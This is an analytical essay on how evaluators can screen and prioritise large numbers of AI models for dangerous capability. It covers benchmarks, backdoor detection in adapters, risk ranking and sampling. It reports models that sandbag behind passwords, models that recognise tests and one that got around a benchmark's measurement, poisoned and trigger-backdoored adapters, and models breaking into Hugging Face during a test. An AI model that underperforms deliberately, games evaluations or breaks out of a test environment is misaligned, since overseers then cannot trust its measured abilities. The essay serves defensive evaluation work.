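Even an accurate measure of a model's knowledge covers only part of what determines whether it can help someone cause harm. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 commercial models on their hazardous knowledge of chemistry and biology, their resistance to repeated attempts to persuade them to help, and how usable their answers were once they complied. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the most resistant models did not give less usable answers when they complied. The estimates are rough with so few models, but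 they give little reason to substitute one measure for the others.

In a trial with 153 novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that did well on relevant written biology benchmarks would help people do laboratory work. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core laboratory sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

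A screen based on written tasks would probably have flagged models like these, and the laboratory trial would not have confirmed that they were dangerous. But the trial doesn't show that the flag was wrong, because only nine people completed the sequence and the results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. Participants with AI also got further through almost every step that Hong and colleagues tracked. The trial shows that a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory, but it was too small to measure how well the score predicts that success.

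### Comparisons and documentation

A model's score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a model that experts have already assessed. Evaluators can then ask whether the new model is more capable, without deciding what a score of 65% means. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to use the same prompts for both models, check whether test questions appeared in the training data, and find out whether low scores are due to the model refusing to answer. They can start with a subset of the questions and run the rest if the results are close to a level that would cause concern. A small increase matters much less in a model far below that level than in one just under it.

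A familiar model is a suitable reference only if its result is known. The CWM comparison shows that the model had no more hazardous knowledge than several that were already public. This helps in judging what its release added, but it cannot show that any of these models is safe.

Documentation is the cheapest indicator to check, and evaluators can search it automatically for signs of dangerous capability, such as training on hacking exercises or biological sequences. The absence of these signs is much less informative, because developers often leave out safety information. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that leading developers rarely reported results for a model both with and without its safeguards. For Llama 3.1, Meta published one sentence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and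 didn't make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek's model card for V3 contained no safety evaluation. Developers of small derivative models usually have fewer staff and less reason to document anything.

An honest description can also omit an important detail. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice. Training on subtly harmful advice made them much more willing to comply with harmful requests than training on correct advice did. A model card could accurately describe either dataset as "medical advice". A description is therefore a good reason to move a model up the list, but seldom to remove it.

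### Signs in weights and internal activity

Adapters, the most common kind of derivative, are small enough that software can inspect their weights without running the model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector for adapters with a hidden trigger, a phrase that switches on harmful behaviour. The weight changes in these adapters were concentrated in fewer directions than those in harmless ones, and the detector separated the two groups cleanly on three model architectures. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) applies a similar idea to identify what an adapter's maker trained it to do.

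These methods mostly detect how someone trained a model or whether it tends to misbehave, and they provide little evidence of whether it can help build a weapon. An attacker who knows which pattern a detector relies on may also be able to train an adapter that lacks that pattern. *W2T* (2026), which describes a way to extract information about an adapter's abilities from its weights, recommends using such tools as aids rather than as definitive judgments about capability or safety.

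In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a frontier model could identify a harmful model from its weights. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text, told it that one was poisoned, and did not let it run code. It picked the poisoned model in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when the researchers had added it afterwards. It correctly distinguished an adapter with a malicious persona from a harmless one in 23 of 32 cases. When the bad adapter contained a hidden trigger, GPT-6 Astra did no better than chance, and it never identified a trigger or described the harmful behaviour.

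This is remarkable for a model reading only lists of numbers, but it isn't yet a usable screening test. Astra was told that one of each pair was bad, so the experiment couldn't measure how often it would flag a harmless model. The false-alarm rate would matter most on a hub where nearly every model is harmless.

Evaluators who can run a model can also measure its internal activity as it answers. In Kaplan's experiment, the internal measurements of a model that reasons before answering changed steadily as the harmful share of its training data increased, but its answers matched those of a model trained on correct advice until that share reached 90%. With the reasoning switched off, the answers shifted too. Evaluators should therefore test a reasoning model in both settings, which means asking each question twice but requires no access to the model's internals. Kaplan studied only two small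 models, only one of which could reason, so it isn't clear how common this is.

### Cheap tests and expert assessments together

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses automated tests, called *scalable evaluations*, that measure proxies for a dangerous capability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI needed these tests to keep up with more frequent model releases, and expert-led deep dives to check that the tests measured the right things.

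If no test score crosses its threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. This saves experts' time, but if they examine mainly the models that the tests flag, they will find false alarms and seldom find dangerous capabilities that the tests missed. To find those, OpenAI would need to run deep dives on some models with low scores.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a response to worrying but inconclusive test results. In August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments of the then-unreleased model Astra, the company decided it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and continued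 testing. Acting before the results were conclusive was sensible, because a pause is easy to reverse.

The Frontier Model Forum divides developers' assessments into three types.

| Assessment | What it tests | Time | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Whether a model is weaker than, or similar to, one already judged acceptable | Days | The benchmarks are only indirectly related to harm |
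| Bottleneck | Whether a model has a specific ability that attackers lack | A few days to a couple of weeks | Experts choose the wrong bottleneck |
| Threat simulation | How much a model helps with a large part of a realistic attack | Much longer, and not feasible for every model | A small trial misses a real effect |

A developer might use the first type for most models, the second for models it can't clear by comparison, and the third for models that get past every known bottleneck. Hong and colleagues' trial was a threat simulation. The Forum suggests that developers could run such studies periodically to learn about the risk from AI in general, then use the results to decide what score on a cheaper test should cause concern. This is a better use of an eight-week trial than clearing one model that its developer will soon replace.

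### False alarms and the cut-off

In the invented case, the screen flagged 18 of the 20 dangerous models and 999 harmless ones. The general formula for the share of flagged models that are dangerous is

*P* = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*))

Here *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *b* the base rate. With *s* = 0.9, *c* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.001, *P* is 1.8%. Perfect sensitivity would raise *P* only to 2.0%. Halving the false alarm rate from 5% to 2.5% would nearly double *P* to 3.5%, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1.

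Evaluators can reduce false alarms by raising the cut-off, but they will then miss more dangerous models. The trade-off depends on how the scores are distributed. The next table assumes that harmless models' scores follow one bell curve and dangerous models' scores follow another of equal width, spaced so that one cut-off gives the screen's original accuracy.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Dangerous models flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Years to evaluate them all, at 40 a year |
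|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 19 | 1,998 | 0.9% | 50 |
| 90% | 95% | 18 | 999 | 1.8% | 25 |
| 73% | 99% | 14.5 | 200 | 7% | 5 |
| 43% | 99.9% | 8.7 | 20 | 30% | 0.7 |

The strictest cut-off misses 11 of the 20 dangerous models. With it, the team would find an average of 8.7 dangerous models in the first year, compared with 0.7 if it tested 40 chosen at random from those flagged at the original cut-off. When a team can't test every model a screen flags, it should start with the highest scores and work down. It should describe the models it never reaches as untested rather than safe.

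The advantage of a strict cut-off depends on the extreme ends of the two bell curves, where real data are scarcest. If dangerous models refuse questions or hide their ability, some will score so low that no reasonable cut-off will catch them. Evaluators also have too few confirmed cases to measure a screen's accuracy well. If a screen flagged 18 of 20 known dangerous models, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. To show that its specificity was at least 99.9%, evaluators would need to run it on about 3,000 models known to be harmless without a single false alarm. Confirming that many models as harmless would take 75 years at 40 full evaluations a year.

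The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but related models will often produce the same one. If most of the 999 false alarms came from ten model families, evaluators might be able to clear them by testing one worst-case variant from each. But evaluators may also miss several dangerous models from the same family, because whatever hid the danger in the parent probably hides it in the derivatives.

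### Low scores that hide ability

**Refusals.** A screen that counts every refusal as a wrong answer will miss some capable models. Suppose a model refuses 40% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right. Without refusals, it would score between 42%, if it got all the refused questions wrong, and 82%, if it got them all right. If the cut-off is 60%, the evaluators can't tell whether the model is above or below it, so they should flag the model or test a version that doesn't refuse.

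On commercial services, a filter may also block a request before the model responds. Jin and colleagues found that this happened to as many as 78.6% of requests in one part of their tests. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using a low-refusal version of the model. They can usually make one from open weights, but for a closed model they depend on the developer to provide it. Bowen and colleagues found that developers used terms such as "low-refusal" without defining them, and that one of Meta's models described as "without guardrails" still refused some requests.

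**Weak elicitation.** OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. Evaluators could apply better elicitation to a small group of models, measure how much the scores rise, and lower the cut-off for the other models accordingly. But the gains vary a lot between models, as the experiment with biological design tools showed, so an average adjustment will be too small for some. Thorough elicitation for every model would solve this problem but eliminate most of the savings from screening.

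*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect models that deliberately scored below their real ability. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging the three that performed normally. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

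The same study found that training a model on a single correct answer from the test restored full ability in every underperforming model. Some honest models improved too, so the gain did not show which models had been hiding their ability. Evaluators don't need to know this for triage and can use the score after training, whatever the reason for the improvement.

This step takes few enough resources to include in a screen when the weights are available, but it has limits. Training on other tests didn't work, nor did training the models to stop refusing. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that has developed its own strategy. Evaluators also need a correct answer to train on, which may be hard to get for the most advanced tasks. If they can't train the model at all, OpenAI's framework suggests using a conservative upper estimate of its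 ability, which in a screen will often mean flagging the model.

**Recognising tests.** To underperform selectively on tests, a model must be able to recognise them, and frontier models often can. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which web-research benchmark it was taking and found a way around the measurement. Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The true rate may be higher because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Kaplan also describes a case in which outside evaluators declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise their test.

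Models that recognise a test don't always change their behaviour. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change as the others, and cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. Evaluators should still prefer tests that are hard to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how easily models distinguish a given benchmark from real use. This measure will probably help more with agent tasks than with exam questions, because a set of 408 multiple-choice questions about chemical weapons is easy to recognise as a test.

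### Tests that lose their value

When nearly every model gets a high score on a test, evaluators can write harder questions, but they then have to run the new test on old reference models too, so that they can compare the scores. A model that has seen leaked answers may look more capable than it is. Keeping the questions private helps prevent this, but once someone sends them to a company's service, the company may be able to record them. Outside researchers also can't check the quality of a private test.

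General scores can miss a narrow skill, such as designing proteins, that makes an otherwise weak model dangerous. Averages can also hide a narrow change in behaviour. In Kaplan's preliminary tests, the overall score across seven kinds of misbehaviour didn't change after harmful training, although two of the seven clearly did. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, warn against relying on a single safety benchmark because results can differ even within one model family.

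Evaluators can run a separate screen for each harm and flag any model that crosses at least one cut-off, but this produces more false alarms. With four independent screens, each with 95% specificity, 18.5% of harmless models would fail at least one. That comes to about 3,700 models in the invented case, compared with 999 for one screen. Keeping the number near 999 would require each screen to have a specificity of almost 99%, which would lower its sensitivity.

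A proxy also becomes less reliable once developers try to influence it. Developers want high scores on general benchmarks, and training aimed at those tests tends to cause false alarms. Because they want low scores on tests of hazardous knowledge, those tests can make a model seem safer than it is. For example, a developer can train a model to "forget" the material in WMDP, but Seth and colleagues cite work in which light fine-tuning brought unlearned hazardous behaviour back. The model's low score would then be wrong after someone else had trained it for a few hours, even if it was accurate when the test was run.

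Evaluators can guard against this by briefly fine-tuning a model on related material before screening it, and by keeping part of the test secret. They should also occasionally check whether models with low scores still do badly in full evaluations. Each check uses one of the 40 places that could have gone to a suspicious model, so a busy team will be tempted to skip it. A team that skips these checks may trust a screen for years after developers have learned how to pass it.

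## Ranking models by hazard and exposure

The screen in the invented case flagged 1,017 models, and the team could fully evaluate 40 a year. Starting with the highest scores is sensible, but a score measures only what a model can do. Two models with the same score carry different risks if anyone can download one and the other runs only inside the company that trained it. Risk ranking therefore orders models by *expected harm*, the harm each could cause multiplied by the probability that it happens.

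### A formula for expected harm

*Hazard* is the harm a model could do if used or left to act in the worst realistic way. *Exposure* is how far it can reach the people and systems through which its hazard would become harm. Existing safeguards, such as refusals, filters and checks on who may open an account, prevent some of that harm. A simple formula combines all of these:

*R* = *H* × *E* × (1 − *S*)

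*R* is the expected harm in a year. *H* is the average harm one serious attempt at misuse would cause without safeguards, minus the harm the attacker could have caused without the model. *E* is the number of serious attempts a year, and *S* is the share of them that the safeguards stop.

The formula assumes that harm adds up from one attempt to the next, that all attempts are about equally dangerous, and that safeguards stop skilled and unskilled attackers at the same rate. The last assumption is probably the least realistic. Filters mostly stop people who wouldn't have got far anyway, so the attempts that get through are likely to be worse than average. Loss of control also fits the formula badly, because it doesn't require a person to attempt any harm. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test, and the break-in didn't depend on outside users. For this risk,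 *E* could be the number of runs in which the model has the tools and permissions to do damage.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a more detailed formula based on an attack tree, a diagram of the ways an attack could unfold. The formula multiplies the probability of each end point by the harm that would result, then adds up the results. This accounts for different kinds of attempts, but evaluators would need a probability for every branch, which is far too much work for thousands of models.

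Even with the simple formula, evaluators should record hazard, exposure and safeguards separately. Suppose a company offers a model only through its own service, where safeguards stop 99% of serious attempts. If someone steals the weights and publishes them, *S* falls to nearly zero and the expected harm rises about a hundredfold, even if the number of attempts stays the same. With separate records, evaluators can quickly update the ranking without reassessing the model's hazard.

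Only a full evaluation would measure hazard properly, so evaluators have to estimate it from indicators that take less work to collect. Errors in those estimates make the ranking less accurate. The ranking also doesn't account for whether a test result would change anyone's decision, which matters when evaluators divide their budget.

### The Global Risk Index for biological tools

One ranking of this kind covers AI-enabled biological tools, specialised models that, for example, design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate. Testing them by trying to misuse them is hard to justify. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, points out that designing a novel virus and testing its virulence would probably be too dangerous and too costly. It suggests that governments begin by regularly reviewing the scientific literature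 for evidence of dangerous capabilities.

The research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced an assessment of this kind in 2025. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models refuse biological requests, cites the full report as *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools: Summary Assessment & Methods Report*. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe, describes six steps:

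1. **Define categories.** The team used eight, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties.
2. **Search.** A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested 196 and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131.
3. **Shortlist.** The team identified 367 tools with potential frontier capabilities, then reduced these to a "minimal set" of 57.
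4. **Map the landscape.** This covered when and where developers had released the tools, and which steps towards harm the tools could help with.
5. **Assess each tool.** The team rated the 57 on their misuse-relevant capabilities, and on their maturity and availability.
6. **Calculate a composite score.** This combined the two ratings and determined what action the team recommended.

The index rated 13 tools red and 15 amber, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. Red indicates high concern and amber means that a tool warrants a case-by-case follow-up assessment, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that protein engineering had more tools in need of immediate action than any other category.

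The capability rating corresponds roughly to hazard, while maturity and availability correspond to exposure, since more people can use a finished tool that is free to download. The two ratings don't measure safeguards separately, but this probably makes little difference because few tools have them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Zakaria's slides don't show how the composite score is calculated, and the method could decide the colour of a tool near a boundary.

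Zakaria presents the index as a way to prioritise tools for deeper assessment, and recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority ones. A red rating therefore gives a tool priority for testing but doesn't establish that it is dangerous. Testers could reduce the apparent conflict between red-teaming and GovAI's warning by doing much of the work on computers. They could also check whether a tool reproduces known results, which GovAI considers less of a problem than creating new knowledge about biological weapons.

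The team chose the 57 tools for their advanced capabilities and to balance different tasks and types of tool. They aren't a random sample, so the 23% red rate can't be used to estimate how many of all 1,131 tools are of high concern. The International AI Safety Report puts the open-source share of red tools at 61.5%, which would be eight of the 13, citing a study whose numbers match the index. But availability helped determine which tools were rated red, so this figure can't show that dangerous tools are more likely than others to be open.

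The shortlisting left 310 tools with potential frontier capabilities unrated. Choosing a varied set works well for surveying a field, but it may leave out a dangerous tool because a similar one is already in the set. The unrated tools that most resemble the 13 red ones would be sensible candidates for the next round.

The index doesn't name the tools it rated. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the ratings or testing the red tools themselves. When Manlangit and colleagues built their own list of protein-engineering models, they found gaps in the databases they used. A general database from the research group Epoch AI included the original RFdiffusion, a protein-design model, but none of its successors, and the influential tool ProteinMPNN was missing.

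### RAND's planned observatory

Most of the 57 tools had come out in the 18 months before the research, so a one-off index goes out of date quickly. RAND is therefore developing the Risk Index Observatory, which is meant to track and assess new tools continuously. RAND plans to add automated web searches for new tools and a semi-automated triage system, in which a specialised language model reads technical descriptions, does a preliminary risk screen and helps decide which tools experts should review first. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will get more detailed assessments.

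This is close to the triage that general-purpose models need, and it leaves the final assessment to people. But developers may leave a capability out of the description, as they may with model cards, so experts should also review a few of the tools that the system ranks low.

RAND also plans a calculator that lets developers enter a tool's characteristics and see its estimated risk. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate. That is wise, since a developer could try different inputs until the estimate was low.

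### Measuring exposure

For biological tools, availability may mean whether a tool is open or restricted. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, for example, is available only to selected researchers. For general-purpose models, evaluators also need to estimate how many people use them and how easily, and they can choose among several imperfect measures. Toxicologists have a similar problem when they estimate how much of a chemical reaches people.

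| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | How often people fetch the model's files | How many people use each downloaded copy |
| Derivatives | How many other models build on it | Whether anyone uses them |
| Hosted access | Whether people can use it without their own hardware | User numbers, which are usually private |
| Ease of local use | Whether a ready-to-run copy works on an ordinary computer | How many people run it |
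| Integration into applications | Which products and tools rely on it | Private software, and whether public projects have users |

Downloads are the easiest of these to count, and a small fraction of models accounts for about half of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used Hugging Face's own logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Of the 1.88 million models on the site, 851,000 had at least 200 downloads, and these accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks included only 2,875 different models, because many reappeared from week to week, but these accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. If harm were proportional to downloads, evaluators could cover about half of it by assessing about 0.15% of the models.

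Downloads don't measure use very well. Hugging Face counts at most one download per user, per model, per day, but software can fetch a model daily without anyone using it. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download a small model, OPT-125M, this way. To reduce the distortion, the study counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. This works well for finding newly popular models, but not for choosing which models to test, because it would ignore an old model that attackers still use.

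Download counts can also disagree. In the study's data, about 55% of models had fewer than 200 downloads, compared with 85.6% in a 2026 count. Even if every model added between the two counts had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about 72%, so the two counts probably define downloads differently.

The download count on the original developer's page may show only a fraction of a model's real exposure, because many people download repackaged copies. In the last year of the data, three groups that mostly repackage other people's models for easier use accounted for more than 22% of downloads of new models. For some analyses, the study traced each download back through the listed parents and credited it to the original model. If a model had several parents, as merges do, the study followed only the first. For triage, it would be safer to count a merge's downloads towards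 every parent, even though this counts some downloads twice.

The study also considered data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, but found that its selection was limited and its figures were skewed towards models without their own commercial service. No single source covers both local and hosted use.

### A census of models without refusals

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, follows one group of derivatives from publication to use. The company searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training, and for related datasets, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. An AI classifier kept 12,360 of the 17,727 candidates found.

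| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of them | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

The compressed copies can share the originals' hazard estimates, but they add a lot of exposure because they run on ordinary computers, so evaluators should add up the exposure of all the copies of each original. Just three accounts produced 52% of the copies.

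10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and identified 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. About 30 such applications appeared each month in mid-2024, compared with between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

The growth seems to have tracked ease of deployment more closely than the number of uploads. It accelerated in mid-2025, as Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models with a single command, was maturing. The big rise in uploads came later, from about 89 original uncensored models a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterward. The descriptions of 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama, while only 14% mentioned downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. One model family that Ollama offers by default was used in 30% of the applications.

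This is useful evidence, but it rests mainly on timing. The later rise in uploads can't have caused growth that began months earlier, but other things might have, such as better AI coding tools. Comparing this growth with that of ordinary AI applications over the same period would help rule these out. 10a Labs also did not check its classifier against human judgments, so all these counts are approximate. Still, evaluators have good reason to move a strong model up the list when a ready-to-run copy appears, without waiting for its download count to rise.

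The number of applications doesn't reliably indicate the number of users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), or roughly seven each. The family behind 30% of the applications did not have the most stars. Another maker's models powered only 109 applications, but these had 4,264 stars in total. But 110 of the applications referred to Telegram, a messaging service where a bot can serve any number of people who never download a model.

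The census also helps evaluators estimate *S*. For open models, they should generally assume that safeguards stop very little, because versions without safeguards are already circulating. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. *S* would be about 26% for these models if everyone gave up after a refusal, but a determined user could rephrase the request or try another model.

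### When one user is enough

How much exposure should count depends on the kind of harm. In a hypothetical example, a weak open model has a million users and a strong one has 500. Neither has working safeguards, and one user in 10,000 makes a serious attempt at misuse each year.

| | Popular weak model | Obscure strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 100 | 0.05 |
| Average harm from an attempt at fraud | $20,000 | $100,000 |
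| Expected harm a year if all attempts are fraud | $2 million | $5,000 |
| Chance that an attempt at a biological attack succeeds because of the model | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a successful attack a year if all attempts are biological | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

For fraud, the popular model is 400 times worse. Each fraud adds a little to the total harm, so the model's many users easily make up for its lower ability. The obscure model is five times worse for a biological attack, because a single success would be a catastrophe and the weaker, popular model brings almost nobody close to one.

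The example probably still understates the risk from the obscure model. It assumes that would-be attackers choose models in the same proportions as everyone else, whereas a serious attacker would look for the strongest model available. If five such attackers found the obscure model in a year, the chance of a successful attack would rise to about 1 in 200. For this kind of harm, whether an attacker can get the model matters much more than whether it has 500 users or 50,000.

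Evaluators therefore need separate rankings for different harms. For fraud and other harms that grow with the number of users, they can multiply hazard by exposure. For harms that need only one capable user, they should rank by hazard first and use exposure mainly to exclude models that no plausible attacker could obtain. They should exclude very few models this way, because a specialised tool may be obscure because it is difficult to use, and Zakaria warns that connecting such tools to general-purpose AI could lower the barriers to misuse.

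Many tools don't need close attention, which makes hazard-first ranking more manageable. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on agents and biological tools focuses on tools that contribute to design, engineering or experimental planning, and mostly leaves out those used for harmless classification, interpretation and quality control.

### Errors in the ranking

Many risk rankings score hazard and exposure from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. These scores are ordinal, meaning they give the order of the levels but not the distance between them, so the product can be badly misleading. Suppose model A scores 5 for hazard and 2 for exposure, and model B scores 3 and 4. Model B ranks higher, by 12 to 10. But if each step in hazard means ten times as much harm per user and each step in exposure means twice as many users, model A has 100 times the harm per user and a quarter of the users, so its expected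 harm is 25 times as high.

Evaluators can fix this by estimating real quantities, even if only to the nearest factor of ten. They could also replace the multiplication with a plain rule, such as sending an expert every tool that has the top capability score and that outsiders can obtain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) assigns biological AI to risk tiers by considering capability, accessibility and possible consequences together. It describes the tiers as a heuristic for coordinating policy, not a validated scoring system.

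Real quantities carry a different risk of error, because they look more exact than they are. In the example of the two models, nobody could measure a success rate of 1 in 10 million. If both success rates could be ten times higher or lower, the yearly chance of an attack would be between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 for the popular model, and between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 2,000 for the obscure one. These ranges overlap, so the order isn't certain. Reporting ranges and grouping models into broad tiers would solve most of this problem. Numbers are still worth using. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* argues that a quantitative approach can reflect the overall uncertainty and show which premises experts disagree about.

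Download data are harder to fix. Someone with many accounts could inflate a model's count despite the daily limit, which would waste evaluators' time. A model's maker could just as easily hide its popularity, which is more worrying. If the maker uploads 100 copies and each gets 150 downloads, the model has 15,000 downloads, but every copy falls below the cut-off of 200 that *Economies of Open Intelligence* used. Comparing the weights would reveal that the copies are the same model. Hugging Face could also share its internal logs with evaluators, since they are more precise than the public counts.

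Neither remedy helps with copies that people share privately or run offline. The download study's records also leave out deleted models. After the 10a Labs census, an account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but other people's copies of the models remained in circulation. Evaluators should treat missing data as unknown exposure rather than zero exposure.

A new model has no downloads on its first day, which is when a test would be most useful. If evaluators ranked models by current downloads, they would not test a new model until it had spread, and nobody can recall open weights after that. They can instead forecast its spread from how quickly people downloaded, compressed and adapted the developer's previous model.

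Rare, extreme harms are the hardest to rank, partly because some scales stop too early. If the top level of a five-point scale covers anything over 100 deaths, an attack that kills a million people gets the same score as one that kills 200. Extending the scale fixes this and can change the ranking a great deal. If each attack has a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in a given year, the larger one causes an average of 50 deaths a year and the smaller one 0.01.

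Evaluators can't correct the probability in the same way, because such attacks are too rare for them to check their estimates against experience. A small error in a tiny probability can move a model from the bottom of the list to the top. Experts can narrow the range of estimates by studying which steps an attacker would still find difficult, but some models will remain high on the list because nobody can rule out a catastrophe.

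## Random, stratified and adaptive sampling

When experts use screens and risk rankings to choose models, they test the ones that already look dangerous. This can't show how many dangerous models exist, or how many of those look harmless. Evaluators have to pick some models at random to estimate these numbers. They can also use sampling to find dangerous models, but a design that suits one purpose can be poor for the other.

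### Counting and finding

In *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) call finding members of a class "active search" and estimating how common they are "active surveying". They tested search on a network of 38,079 research papers linked by citations, 2,198 of which had appeared at one conference. Starting from a single paper from that conference, their program looked up 500 others, using each result to decide where to look next. The best version found 187 papers from the conference, while a random choice would have found about 29. But the same 500 papers would greatly overestimate how common the conference's papers were, because 37% of the 500 came from the conference, compared with less than 6% of the network.

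The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and has a separate programme that audits suspicious returns to collect the unpaid tax. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could do both. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and used several methods to choose 600 returns a year from it.

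| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found under $200 | Average error of the estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest, some at random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Random, weighted towards risk | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

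Auditing the riskiest tax returns found more than three times as much money as random auditing, but its estimate of the total was consistently wrong. Choosing about a tenth of the returns at random cut that error by more than half and cost little money.

The risk-weighted method sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment and draws more of them from the riskier groups. It then corrects for this by dividing each result by that return's chance of selection:

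*T* = Σ *yᵢ* / *πᵢ*

*T* is the estimated total, *yᵢ* is the unpaid tax found on return *i*, and *πᵢ* is the probability that the method would choose it. A return with a 1 in 50 chance of selection stands for 50 returns. The estimate is right on average, but it varied more between runs than the estimate from random auditing, because a few returns that were unlikely to be chosen had large weights.

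AI evaluators probably can't combine the two tasks as efficiently. Almost half of the randomly audited tax returns had an error of at least $200, whereas only one model in 1,000 is dangerous in the invented case. The researchers also had 500 pieces of information about each return, but the listings for many real models on a public hub don't include the parent model.

### Three ways to draw a sample

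In a simple random sample, every model on the list has the same chance of selection. Toxicologists used a random sample in 1984 to estimate how many chemicals lacked basic safety tests. The method needs no theory about which models are dangerous, so a wrong theory can't bias it. But it wastes tests when most of the danger lies in a small part of the list.

A stratified sample divides the list into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. Model families make natural strata. The simplest approach is to give each family a share of the tests in proportion to its size. To estimate the total as precisely as possible, evaluators can instead use a formula named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

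*nₕ* = *n* × *Nₕσₕ* / Σ *Nₖσₖ*, where *σₕ* = √(*pₕ*(1 − *pₕ*))

Here *n* is the total number of tests, *nₕ* the number for family *h*, *Nₕ* the number of models in that family, and *pₕ* the share of those models that are dangerous. The sum is over all families. A family gets more tests if it is larger or its members are harder to predict.

Suppose the 20,000 distinct models in the invented case fall into three groups. A strong family has 1,000 models, 15 of them dangerous. A middling family has 4,000 models, four of them dangerous. The remaining 15,000 models are weak, and one of them is dangerous. The evaluators have 300 tests.

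| Design | Tests in each group (strong, middling, weak) | Dangerous models found, on average | Chance of finding any | Typical error in the estimated total of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 15, 60, 225 | 0.3 | 26% | 36 |
| Neyman's formula | About 100 each | 1.6 | About 80% | 21 |
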